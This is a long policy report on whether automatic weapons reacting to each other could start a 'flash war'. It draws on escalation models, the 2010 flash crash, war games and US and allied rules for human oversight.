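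Whether an exchange escalates also depends on luck. Even at 60%, an exchange that begins with a single shot dies out two times in three, because one or more of the early replies may not come, while one that begins with ten shots dies out less than 2% of the time. Armies could see several small incidents die out and wrongly conclude that their systems are safe together.

The half-second interval determines how far the exchange grows before anyone can step in, but not whether it grows. A person may need three seconds to understand the situation, and in that time half-second replies triple the volume of fire. If each reply took a minute, that person could intervene before the first reply.

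### The arguments for a flash war

Scharre's main warning in Foreign Policy (2018) is that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Altmann and Sauer explain that this is hard to fix because no authority can impose a halt on two hostile states the way an exchange's authority can on every trader.

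One state could still build a limit into its own guns. In the two-gun model, that would be enough to end the exchange, which continues only while both sides fire. But the state would have to stop shooting while the other side was still firing, which would be hard to accept if the attack might be real.

Altmann and Sauer describe a more dangerous setting than a border gun. Two swarms of armed drones are close to each other during a political crisis, and each could destroy the other by attacking first. Their software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a malfunction could set off a counter-attack. The two armies cannot test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because neither will share its software with the other.

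They support the argument with civilian cases, including the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. In another case, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The case shows that two simple rules can produce a result that neither owner wanted. The price rose for weeks, until one seller noticed.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, take the idea to its extreme in a fictional scenario. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software of vast drone fleets. Crossing one line triggers a counter-attack that crosses a deeper one, and the conflict eventually kills almost everyone. They present this as a possibility and assign it no probability. In the feedback model, it would require the multiplier to stay above 1 all the way from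 a border violation to a world war. Their most useful addition is that reversing the process is politically as well as practically difficult, because the leaders in the story look weak to their own people when they try.

### What would slow or stop the loop

A defence that shoots only at incoming munitions need not provoke return fire. If Phalanx destroys a missile or Trophy destroys a rocket, the interception itself does not threaten the attacker, so the multiplier is close to zero however fast the system is. Altmann and Sauer distinguish these defences, which they call automatic, from the autonomous weapons that worry them. They add that automatically targeting the source of incoming fire blurs the line between defence and offence.

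The flash-war argument therefore applies much more strongly to automatic counter-fire than to interception, although both may react in under a second. Interception still carries some risk of escalation, because a defence that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile can kill the crew and give the other side a reason to retaliate.

Ammunition sets another limit. If the two guns have 100 rounds between them and start with a single shot, they run out after about eight seconds in the growing case. The 38-fold growth every ten seconds therefore can't last long. But 100 rounds fired across a border can kill many people, and the two governments may care more about those deaths than about the guns being empty. Cheap drones would raise the limit. Altmann and Sauer cite a US demonstration with 103 small drones and plans to 3D print such drones in large batches.

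Flight time slows the loop only if a system waits for something to arrive. Two acoustic counter-fire guns 600 m apart must each wait about 1.7 s for the sound of the other's shot, so 20 responses take about 35 s instead of 10 s. Cameras that detect the flash remove most of that delay. The swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe react to movement before anyone has fired, so a weapon's flight time does not delay them.

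The strongest reply to the worry about escalation is that leaders still have to authorise a wider war. Two opposing guns can hit only targets in range, and they exchange fire automatically only if somebody has switched both to automatic. Bombing the other side's airfields takes an order from someone else. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, similarly argues that common fears about military AI leave out the larger process through which armed forces use weapons. It rates the risks behind those fears as low, but it measures them by civilian casualties and fratricide, not by escalation.

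If this reply is right, the most likely result of the loop is a very short battle, followed by a human decision about what to do next. To argue that a flash war would follow, Scharre and those who share his view must also assume either that governments have put long-range weapons under automatic control too, or that the battle would leave leaders feeling they have to respond.

People can also escalate a conflict step by step without software. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military publication, recounts an exchange on 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russia eventually intervened to calm the situation.

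The paper attributes this to the use of a drone, because Iran would probably not have risked a crew on such a mission. That is plausible, but people decided on the retaliation, and some of the heaviest strikes followed the loss of a crewed aircraft. The paper also cites war games by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. The episode is better evidence that governments take more risks when they can use drones than that fast machines escalate by themselves.

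### Accidents that look like attacks

A single mistaken shot can start a war if the other side believes it was deliberate and chooses to respond, even without a feedback loop between automated systems.

In a passage from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* quoted by Gizmodo, Scharre (2016) warns that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type might have the same fault and fail at the same time. Software errors differ from most human errors in this respect. An army can plausibly call it a mistake when one frightened soldier in 50 fires without cause, but if 50 guns with identical software all fired at once, it would look very much as if they had been ordered to fire.

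Sceptics can fairly object that governments do not treat every accident as an attack. The Forge argues from the Vincennes case that they often do, since Iran's leaders called the destruction of Flight 655 a deliberate massacre. It also blames the ship's automated system, although the crew misread the airliner's path. Iranian anger lasted for decades, yet Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown and did not widen the fighting. A government may believe that an accident was deliberate and still decide that it cannot take on another enemy.

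Automation could make it easier or harder for two governments to back down after an attack. Blaming a software malfunction lets both do so without losing face. But a government that attacked deliberately could give the same excuse, so its rival has reason to doubt it. The risk of escalation depends on whether the accused government can show what its weapon did and whether its rival wants to believe the explanation.

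False warnings are a related reason for caution. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. According to Altmann and Sauer, the causes of Cold War false alarms ranged from sunlight reflected off clouds to a training tape accidentally loaded into a warning system. People caught these errors partly because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so they had time to check.

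### Less time for leaders

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the case that faster conventional war puts pressure on leaders. They may fear losing so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Hurry also pushes people towards the rapid, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and away from the slower, more deliberate System 2.

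Even a short delay can give a leader time to cancel an attack. In 2019, after Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran. According to The Forge, he called it off less than an hour before it was due, over concerns about escalation and proportionality. The United States used cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries instead. If software had launched the strike as soon as the aircraft was lost, Trump would have had no time to reconsider.

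Horowitz also makes the opposite argument, that leaders have more time to think when software recognises a missile launch sooner. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and staff spend four of them detecting it and checking the warning, which leaves leaders six. If software cuts the detecting and checking to one minute, leaders have nine. But if the enemy also buys missiles that arrive in five minutes, leaders have only four. Faster machines give leaders more time if they cut more minutes from detection and checking than from the missile's flight, and less time if they cut fewer.

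In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect machine-speed fighting and automation bias to increase the risk of unintended escalation, but they also think well-used automation could reduce accidents and give people more time in a crisis. Scharre and Horowitz therefore disagree less than their best-known phrases suggest. Both want people to get information faster and are wary of letting machines make faster decisions.

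The gain depends on whether leaders can trust the warning. Real nuclear attacks are too rare to train software on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. A leader who has nine minutes to decide but spends six of them wondering whether the computer is wrong has gained nothing over the old system.

A sub-second weapon such as Trophy also does not shorten anyone's decision about nuclear war. Horowitz points out that war plans already allow for conventional defeat and for short, stressful decisions, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. An attack on a shared radar or communications centre, intended only to win a conventional battle, could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

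### Pressure to strike first

The duel also helps to explain why speed might tempt a government to start a war it would rather avoid. Suppose leaders value peace at 100, a victorious war at 50 and defeat at 0, and that whichever side strikes first wins with probability *P*. They have to guess the chance that the other side is about to attack. Striking first looks better than waiting once that guess exceeds:

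*threshold = (2 − P) / (1 + P)*

| Chance that the first to strike wins | Leaders strike first if they put the chance of an attack above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100%, so never |
| 70% | 76% |
| 98% | 52% |

The percentages in the left-hand column come from duels between guns and are only illustrative when applied to countries. They show how a large first-strike advantage lowers the level of suspicion at which a peaceful government would attack. Each side also has more reason to be suspicious because it knows the other is making the same calculation.

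Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms would increase this advantage. Swarms put no soldiers at risk, may be cheap, and can attack from many directions at once. A small drone might carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to damage an antenna, sensor or air intake that a nuclear force depends on. The possibility of such a strike would make the other side more nervous, even if the attacker doubted it would work.

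The result changes if the victim can always retaliate, because a surprise attack then leads to disaster for both sides and striking first is never better than waiting. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability, and Horowitz thinks it matters more than anything else in the debate. The more confident states are that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less reason they have to take risks with automation. He expects countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to take those risks.

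Horowitz is also less convinced than Altmann and Sauer that AI will expose those forces. A mobile missile launcher can move after it is found. If it drives at 36 km/h and the weapon takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher can be 6 km away by then. Small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if sensors, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

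Reliable defences can reduce the pressure to strike first by protecting the forces that would retaliate. If a ship or missile base can survive a surprise attack, its government can wait to check whether a warning is real. The same equipment can have the opposite effect if it protects the attacker. A country that could destroy most of an enemy's missiles and intercept the few that remained might think it could strike first without suffering serious retaliation. This fear helped persuade the Cold War powers to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. A close-in gun on a single destroyer raises this problem far less than a shield over a country.

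Altmann and Sauer say the escalation mechanisms they describe would not take effect if only one side had autonomous weapons. Their argument therefore does not apply to many recent wars, including the US campaign against the Houthis, but it could apply to a crisis between the United States and China or Russia.

### Delegating the decision in advance

A government that fears losing its leaders in a sudden attack can adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation instead of striking first. Launch on warning means firing its missiles while the enemy's are still in flight, and pre-delegation means giving commanders advance authority to launch. Horowitz lists both as possible results of faster conventional war.

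The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows that the temptation to automate military decisions is older than modern AI. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond to its messages, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Such a system creates a risk of accidental war, but it could also have made leaders calmer, because they did not need to launch on a doubtful warning to ensure retaliation.

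Delegation might also deter an enemy. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Horowitz's alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading Cuba fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow knew this, it alone would choose between peace and war, and its ships might turn back. But Moscow would have to believe that the American ships would fire automatically. Altmann and Sauer note, in discussing how to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, that such a weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one and differ only in a single software setting. An enemy who cannot see the setting may assume that the Americans are bluffing and sail on.

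Horowitz doubts that many governments would choose this. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own options in a crisis, and armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, above all nuclear ones. He admits that Russia is a large exception, because it has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. His argument also assumes that governments notice when they have limited their options. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to be readied without intending to delegate the decision to fire, and the order led to the destruction of an F/A-18.

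Horowitz expects the risk to stability to change as people gain experience with a new technology. He thinks it is greatest at first, when they trust the technology too much. After disappointments they may trust it too little and ignore useful warnings. Eventually their trust should match its performance. These are predictions, and he acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

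It also assumes that people get enough practice to learn from. A navy that faces drones every week can learn how far to trust its guns. Two rival armies have no comparable way to learn how their automatic weapons would behave against each other outside an actual crisis.

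## Trading crashes and war games as indirect tests

No documented war has begun with automatic weapons reacting to each other, so the evidence on whether one could is indirect. Some comes from stock markets, where computers react to each other within milliseconds, and some from war games, where people play out an imagined crisis. Markets show that automated systems can turn one clumsy decision into a large loss within minutes, but markets can stop and undo some of the damage, which armies can't. War games mostly test what leaders decide after an incident and provide little evidence about speed.

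### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece. The main indices were down more than 4% when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that almost as fast, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

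The regulators traced the fall to a single large sale. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against further losses. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the sale.

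That rule was flawed because heavy trading doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm sells 900. If the traders' computers then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though no additional buyer wants to keep any.

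During the flash crash, in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The regulators call this "hot potato" trading. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who wanted to unload contracts sold a net total of about 80,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who wanted to keep them bought about 50,000. That left some 30,000 contracts with traders who did not want to hold them for long.

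Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which suggests that they amplified the crash without starting it. Drum (2010), writing in Mother Jones, quotes a New York Times summary of the regulators' report that ruled out market manipulation. In 2015, however, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, but the orders were a form of decoy, meant to make other traders and their computers react to a sale that would never happen.

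### The five-second pause

CME, the exchange that runs E-Mini trading, has an automatic safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. When CME's computer calculates that a chain would move the price too far, it stops all trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders can still submit new orders during the pause, and the computer can match these against the waiting stop-loss orders, as FIA, a futures-industry association, explains.

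The pause began at 2:45:28. When trading resumed five seconds later, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The investment company's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes of mostly rising prices, at more than twice its earlier rate. Prices therefore recovered without the original seller stopping, because other traders had become willing to buy.

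According to CME Group (2010), the pause led to the rally by allowing traders to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces a similar explanation from the regulators' report, that a pause gives people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. Still, this was one crash, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. E-Mini prices had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, so bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. FIA also notes that far fewer orders were waiting in the market after the pause than before the crash, even though the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal.

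The pause did not protect individual shares either. Many trading firms had set safety thresholds that made their systems hold back when prices moved strangely. This was sensible for each firm, but their combined withdrawal made the crash worse. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, so few genuine offers remained that some shares traded for less than a penny and others for $100,000.

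Drum's conclusion that "this stuff isn't even happening at human speeds anymore" is true of the hot-potato trading but not of the whole crash. Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the pause, which is long enough for a person to notice that an algorithm is selling into a falling market. The algorithm still completed its order. The people responsible had time to act, as did those responsible for the USS Gettysburg's attack on American fighters, in which almost five minutes passed before anyone ordered a cease-fire.

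An advisory committee thought the exchange's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. For individual shares, the SEC approved a much longer halt that June. A 10% move within five minutes would stop trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

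### Price swings in under a second

Much smaller crashes happen far faster. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for swings that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a swing only if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 swings, or about 14 per trading day. They published a later version of the paper in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

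Johnson and colleagues argue that markets behave differently at these speeds. People and machines trade together on timescales above about a second, but only machines can react during crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. The researchers think that many of these machines use the same few strategies. If so, these events are the closest thing on record to machines reacting to each other before people can intervene.

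But a price can also crash in milliseconds without any such reaction. Suppose buyers have offered to take 100 shares at each cent from $10.00 down to $9.90. One order to sell 1,100 shares uses up all those offers. The price falls ten times in a row and loses 1%, which meets the definition even though only one seller has acted. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order accounted for most of the price change in at least 60% of the events studied. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years of US data and likewise concluded that liquidity, the supply of offers waiting in the market, plays the dominant role.

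The 18,520 events therefore show that automated markets often move too fast for a person to stop them, but they are much weaker evidence of machines reacting to each other in a loop. In military terms, many of the events are more like one gun firing a long burst by mistake.

Delayed data can also mislead a fast system. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots when trades took place against when the market as a whole received the reports. Trades that happened one after another sometimes appeared at the same moment, so a computer that relies on those reports can't easily determine which came first. Two automatic guns with delayed data could have the same difficulty determining which of them fired first.

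### How far markets resemble weapons

Traders on an exchange accept the same rules, and the exchange records the time of every order, so regulators could reconstruct 14 seconds of trading months later and then change the rules for everyone. If two armies fired on each other across a border, each would have only its own records and good reasons to keep them secret, and neither would have to change anything afterward.

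CME could halt E-Mini trading because every order passed through its computers, but it had no power over the exchanges that traded shares. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed automatic trading in some shares, trading continued elsewhere. The SEC and CFTC's (2010) preliminary findings from that May also mention "declarations of self help", by which one exchange stops sending orders to another that responds too slowly. These exchanges failed to slow down together even though they had the same regulator and were not enemies, so two hostile armies would presumably find it harder.

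Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards, all at prices over 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. Someone who sold at half price still had to accept the loss, and CME asked for uniform cancellation rules because traders need to know in advance which trades will stand. The losses were in money, though, which someone could in principle repay. Governments can pay compensation for people killed by mistake, but they can't reverse the deaths, which may provoke retaliation.

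Opponents in a war also want to harm each other. Traders compete and sometimes cheat, as Sarao did, but most want a good price. When a share becomes cheap enough, some have a reason to buy, and their buying slows or reverses the fall. Being fired on gives neither side in a war a similar reason to stop firing.

In one way, though, weapons should be easier to control than markets. When trading firms withdrew in 2010, the market lost buyers it needed, and prices fell further. A gun that stops firing helps end the exchange of fire, so safety limits that each side installs separately could work better for guns than they did for traders.

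The 2010 crash is good evidence that several automated systems, each following a sensible rule, can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It also shows that testing each system alone may not reveal the problem. But it can't be used to estimate how often guns or drones would produce such results, because most of what ended the crash is missing from a battlefield.

### RAND's game with automated forces

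Trading crashes don't involve decisions by military or political leaders, so they can't show whether a clash between machines would lead people to start a war. War games at least include those decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, reports on a game set in a future East Asia. In the game, China faces the United States and allies including Japan, and both sides have large numbers of autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move.

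China first announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system, but this made little difference because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, while China only watched.

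China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side couldn't work out the purpose, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game.

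China retaliated with a large missile attack on the fleet near the islands. Missile defences stopped some of the missiles, but the fleet suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, although the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND's summary states that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame." The sequence of moves provides little support for this. The crisis became a war through the sinking of the submarine and the missile attack that followed, and RAND's account presents both as responses to earlier losses. RAND attributes the escalation to misunderstanding of China's AI and a belief that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was relatively safe. The fastest weapons mentioned in the account are missile defences. Switching them to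 automatic provoked no response, and they later protected the fleet.

Speed may have mattered in ways the account of the war game leaves out. But players around a table can't experience a half-second exchange of fire. The organisers have to decide what the machines did and tell the players, so the result depends partly on what the organisers already believe about machine speed.

The game is more informative about how people and machines divide the work. RAND concluded that escalation is less likely if people make the decisions and most of the forces exposed to attack are machines, because a person can intervene and the losses are less painful. Escalation is more likely if machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, and China was closer to the riskier one. However, the safer arrangement left the Americans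 and Japanese reacting to China's moves, so a government might reject it for military reasons.

RAND calls its report exploratory, and the foundation cautions that a war game's outcome depends on who plays it. A single game is also a small sample. If it escalates, the true rate of escalation among similar games could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The game shows that experts can imagine such a crisis, which is useful for finding problems but not for predicting how often they occur.

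### Lost drones and lost crews

A game is more informative when researchers repeat it and change one thing. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, did this with 28 players who had military experience. He randomly divided them into seven teams, each playing a US military planning group. Every team read that the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone in four games and a crewed MC-12 in the other three, where all four people aboard died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

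| What the teams recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The split over strikes is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the probability that all three would be in the crewed group is one in 35. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. With only four drone teams, the true share of such teams that would choose strikes could be as high as 60%.

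The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players in the drone games joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crew, one army colonel said the gloves were off. Players in both groups often worried about looking weak, so that worry doesn't explain why only one group chose strikes. The drone teams seem to have felt that a protest or a show of force was enough to protect America's reputation.

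They still did more than protest. One team planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. If the fighters had pilots, the escorts would have put people back within range of the missiles that shot down the drone.

Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. Like the war-game players, they favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The crewed games involved both a person in the aircraft and four deaths, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. The survey suggests that the deaths don't account for the whole effect.

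Real incidents sometimes follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels and supply convoys that Turkey supported. The cases differed in other ways, and the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, but they are at least consistent with the war games.

RAND's game seems to contradict this, because the loss of uncrewed aircraft led Japan and the United States to sink a crewed submarine. But the two findings may be compatible, since Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to one shootdown, while RAND's players had already seen two blockades and the sinking of a ship. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue, and at least one of his teams threatened to use force the next time.

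Drones may also make incidents more common. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, reports his view that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations. Whether that is safer overall depends on how many more incidents there are and how much less likely each one is to escalate. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns but each was only a quarter as likely to cause a wider conflict, the total risk would fall by a quarter. With six times as many shootdowns, it would rise by half.

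These experiments are only indirect evidence about automatic weapons, because they varied whether the aircraft had a crew but not whether a person or a machine fired at it. An automatic gun that destroys a drone may provoke little retaliation, but if it killed a patrol, the situation would resemble the crewed games, in which every team chose strikes. The experiments also did not test whether saying "our software malfunctioned" would calm the other side. Researchers could easily test this by giving every team the same scenario, in which a crew is killed, and telling half of them that the missile battery fired by itself.

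### Games with AI players

Some researchers now have AI systems play the leaders in war games. In a game about Taiwan in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI-led American council acted more cautiously than a human one. China invaded when it faced the AI-led council and backed down against the humans, who had sent more aggressive signals early in the crisis. This may show that caution can invite an attack, or only how one group of Chinese players behaved. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players could set a new AI weapon to fire automatically and later learned that it had misfired. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and the results varied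 by model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes escalation in such games, and call for properly calibrated experiments. These games all test how a model chooses among policies, which has little to do with how quickly a gun returns fire.

### Testing speed directly

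In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) came somewhat closer to comparing different levels of control in combat. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. But they had to write rules and combat statistics for those vehicles, so if one type won more often, that would partly reflect the numbers they had chosen. Such a game can show which assumptions affect the outcome, but researchers still have to measure reaction times and hit rates in the field.

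A direct test of escalation would give every team the same crisis and change only the speed of the weapons. Some teams would have guns that return fire within half a second, while others would have guns that wait ten seconds for a person to approve. The organisers could simulate the first exchange of fire on a computer, then let the players decide what to do next. That would separate the damage done before anyone can react from the decisions people make afterwards.

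Such a test would need many more players than the existing games. If a wider war followed in 20% of the slow games and 40% of the fast ones, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With four players in each game, that comes to 640 people, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28. Researchers could recruit students to reach that number, but students might not make the same decisions as officers.

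War games don't need human players to test the part of an exchange that happens in under a second. An army could run two copies of its own counter-fire software against each other thousands of times and record how often a stray shot leads to a growing exchange. The army still wouldn't know how a rival's software would respond, but if its own software escalates against a copy of itself, it has found a serious fault without anyone being shot.

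## Rules and design measures for human oversight

Many governments accept automatic fire at incoming missiles and rockets, as long as people set its limits beforehand and can switch it off. Governments disagree about automatic fire at people, and about whether a treaty should restrict it. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Governments cannot use a treaty or hotline to intervene within a second, so in the fastest engagements human control depends on limits that people have built into the weapon or set before switching it on.

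### The US directive

The main American policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central requirement is that weapon designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not require a person to approve each shot.

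Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that means the operator approves each engagement, it is wrong, because the directive also covers weapons that need no such approval and explains how officials can authorise them. War on the Rocks also notes that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon.

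The directive requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. The armed forces must test it realistically, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and give operators a clear way to switch functions off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

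Some automatic defences do not need the senior reviews. The exemption covers supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or vehicle, or a base with people in it, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It also covers supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases the weapon may engage only equipment, not people, and it still needs testing, a legal review and trained operators.

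Phalanx seems to fit the exemption if a sailor supervises it. An active protection system is harder to classify because nobody can stop an interception that takes a fifth of a second. Under the directive, a weapon counts as supervised if operators can end its engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The crew could switch the system off after one mistake, so it qualifies only if the damage from a first mistake is acceptable. A gun that automatically fires back at a sniper targets a person, so it would need the senior reviews, but the officials could approve it.

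"Materiel" ordinarily includes aircraft and vehicles with people inside. A supervised air-defence battery protecting a base could therefore be exempt from the senior reviews even though it might shoot down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Someone who accepts the directive's general approach could still reasonably want to limit the exemption to defences against rockets, missiles and other munitions.

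### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending in July, and no new version seems to be public as of late November. The 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy, but it may no longer be current.

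Unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April points towards more automation. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future argues that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which is close to Robert Work's 2016 warning. The doctrine forecasts this change but does not order it. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

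Congress may put the existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a defense secretary could not remove it by rewriting a directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law with that requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. However, a law that repeated the word "appropriate" would leave the amount of judgment as undefined as it is now.

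### Britain, Türkiye and the Red Cross

Britain and NATO use similarly flexible terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. A ship's gun in automatic mode could probably meet either standard if its supervisor was well trained. British doctrine also aims for "meaningful human control", a phrase many treaty supporters use. But it seeks this through human involvement suited to the context, and very little involvement is possible when a missile is four seconds away.

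At UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript made by speech recognition. The delegate added that the text under discussion did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised, including for self-protection. Crews use Phalanx and Trophy in much this way.

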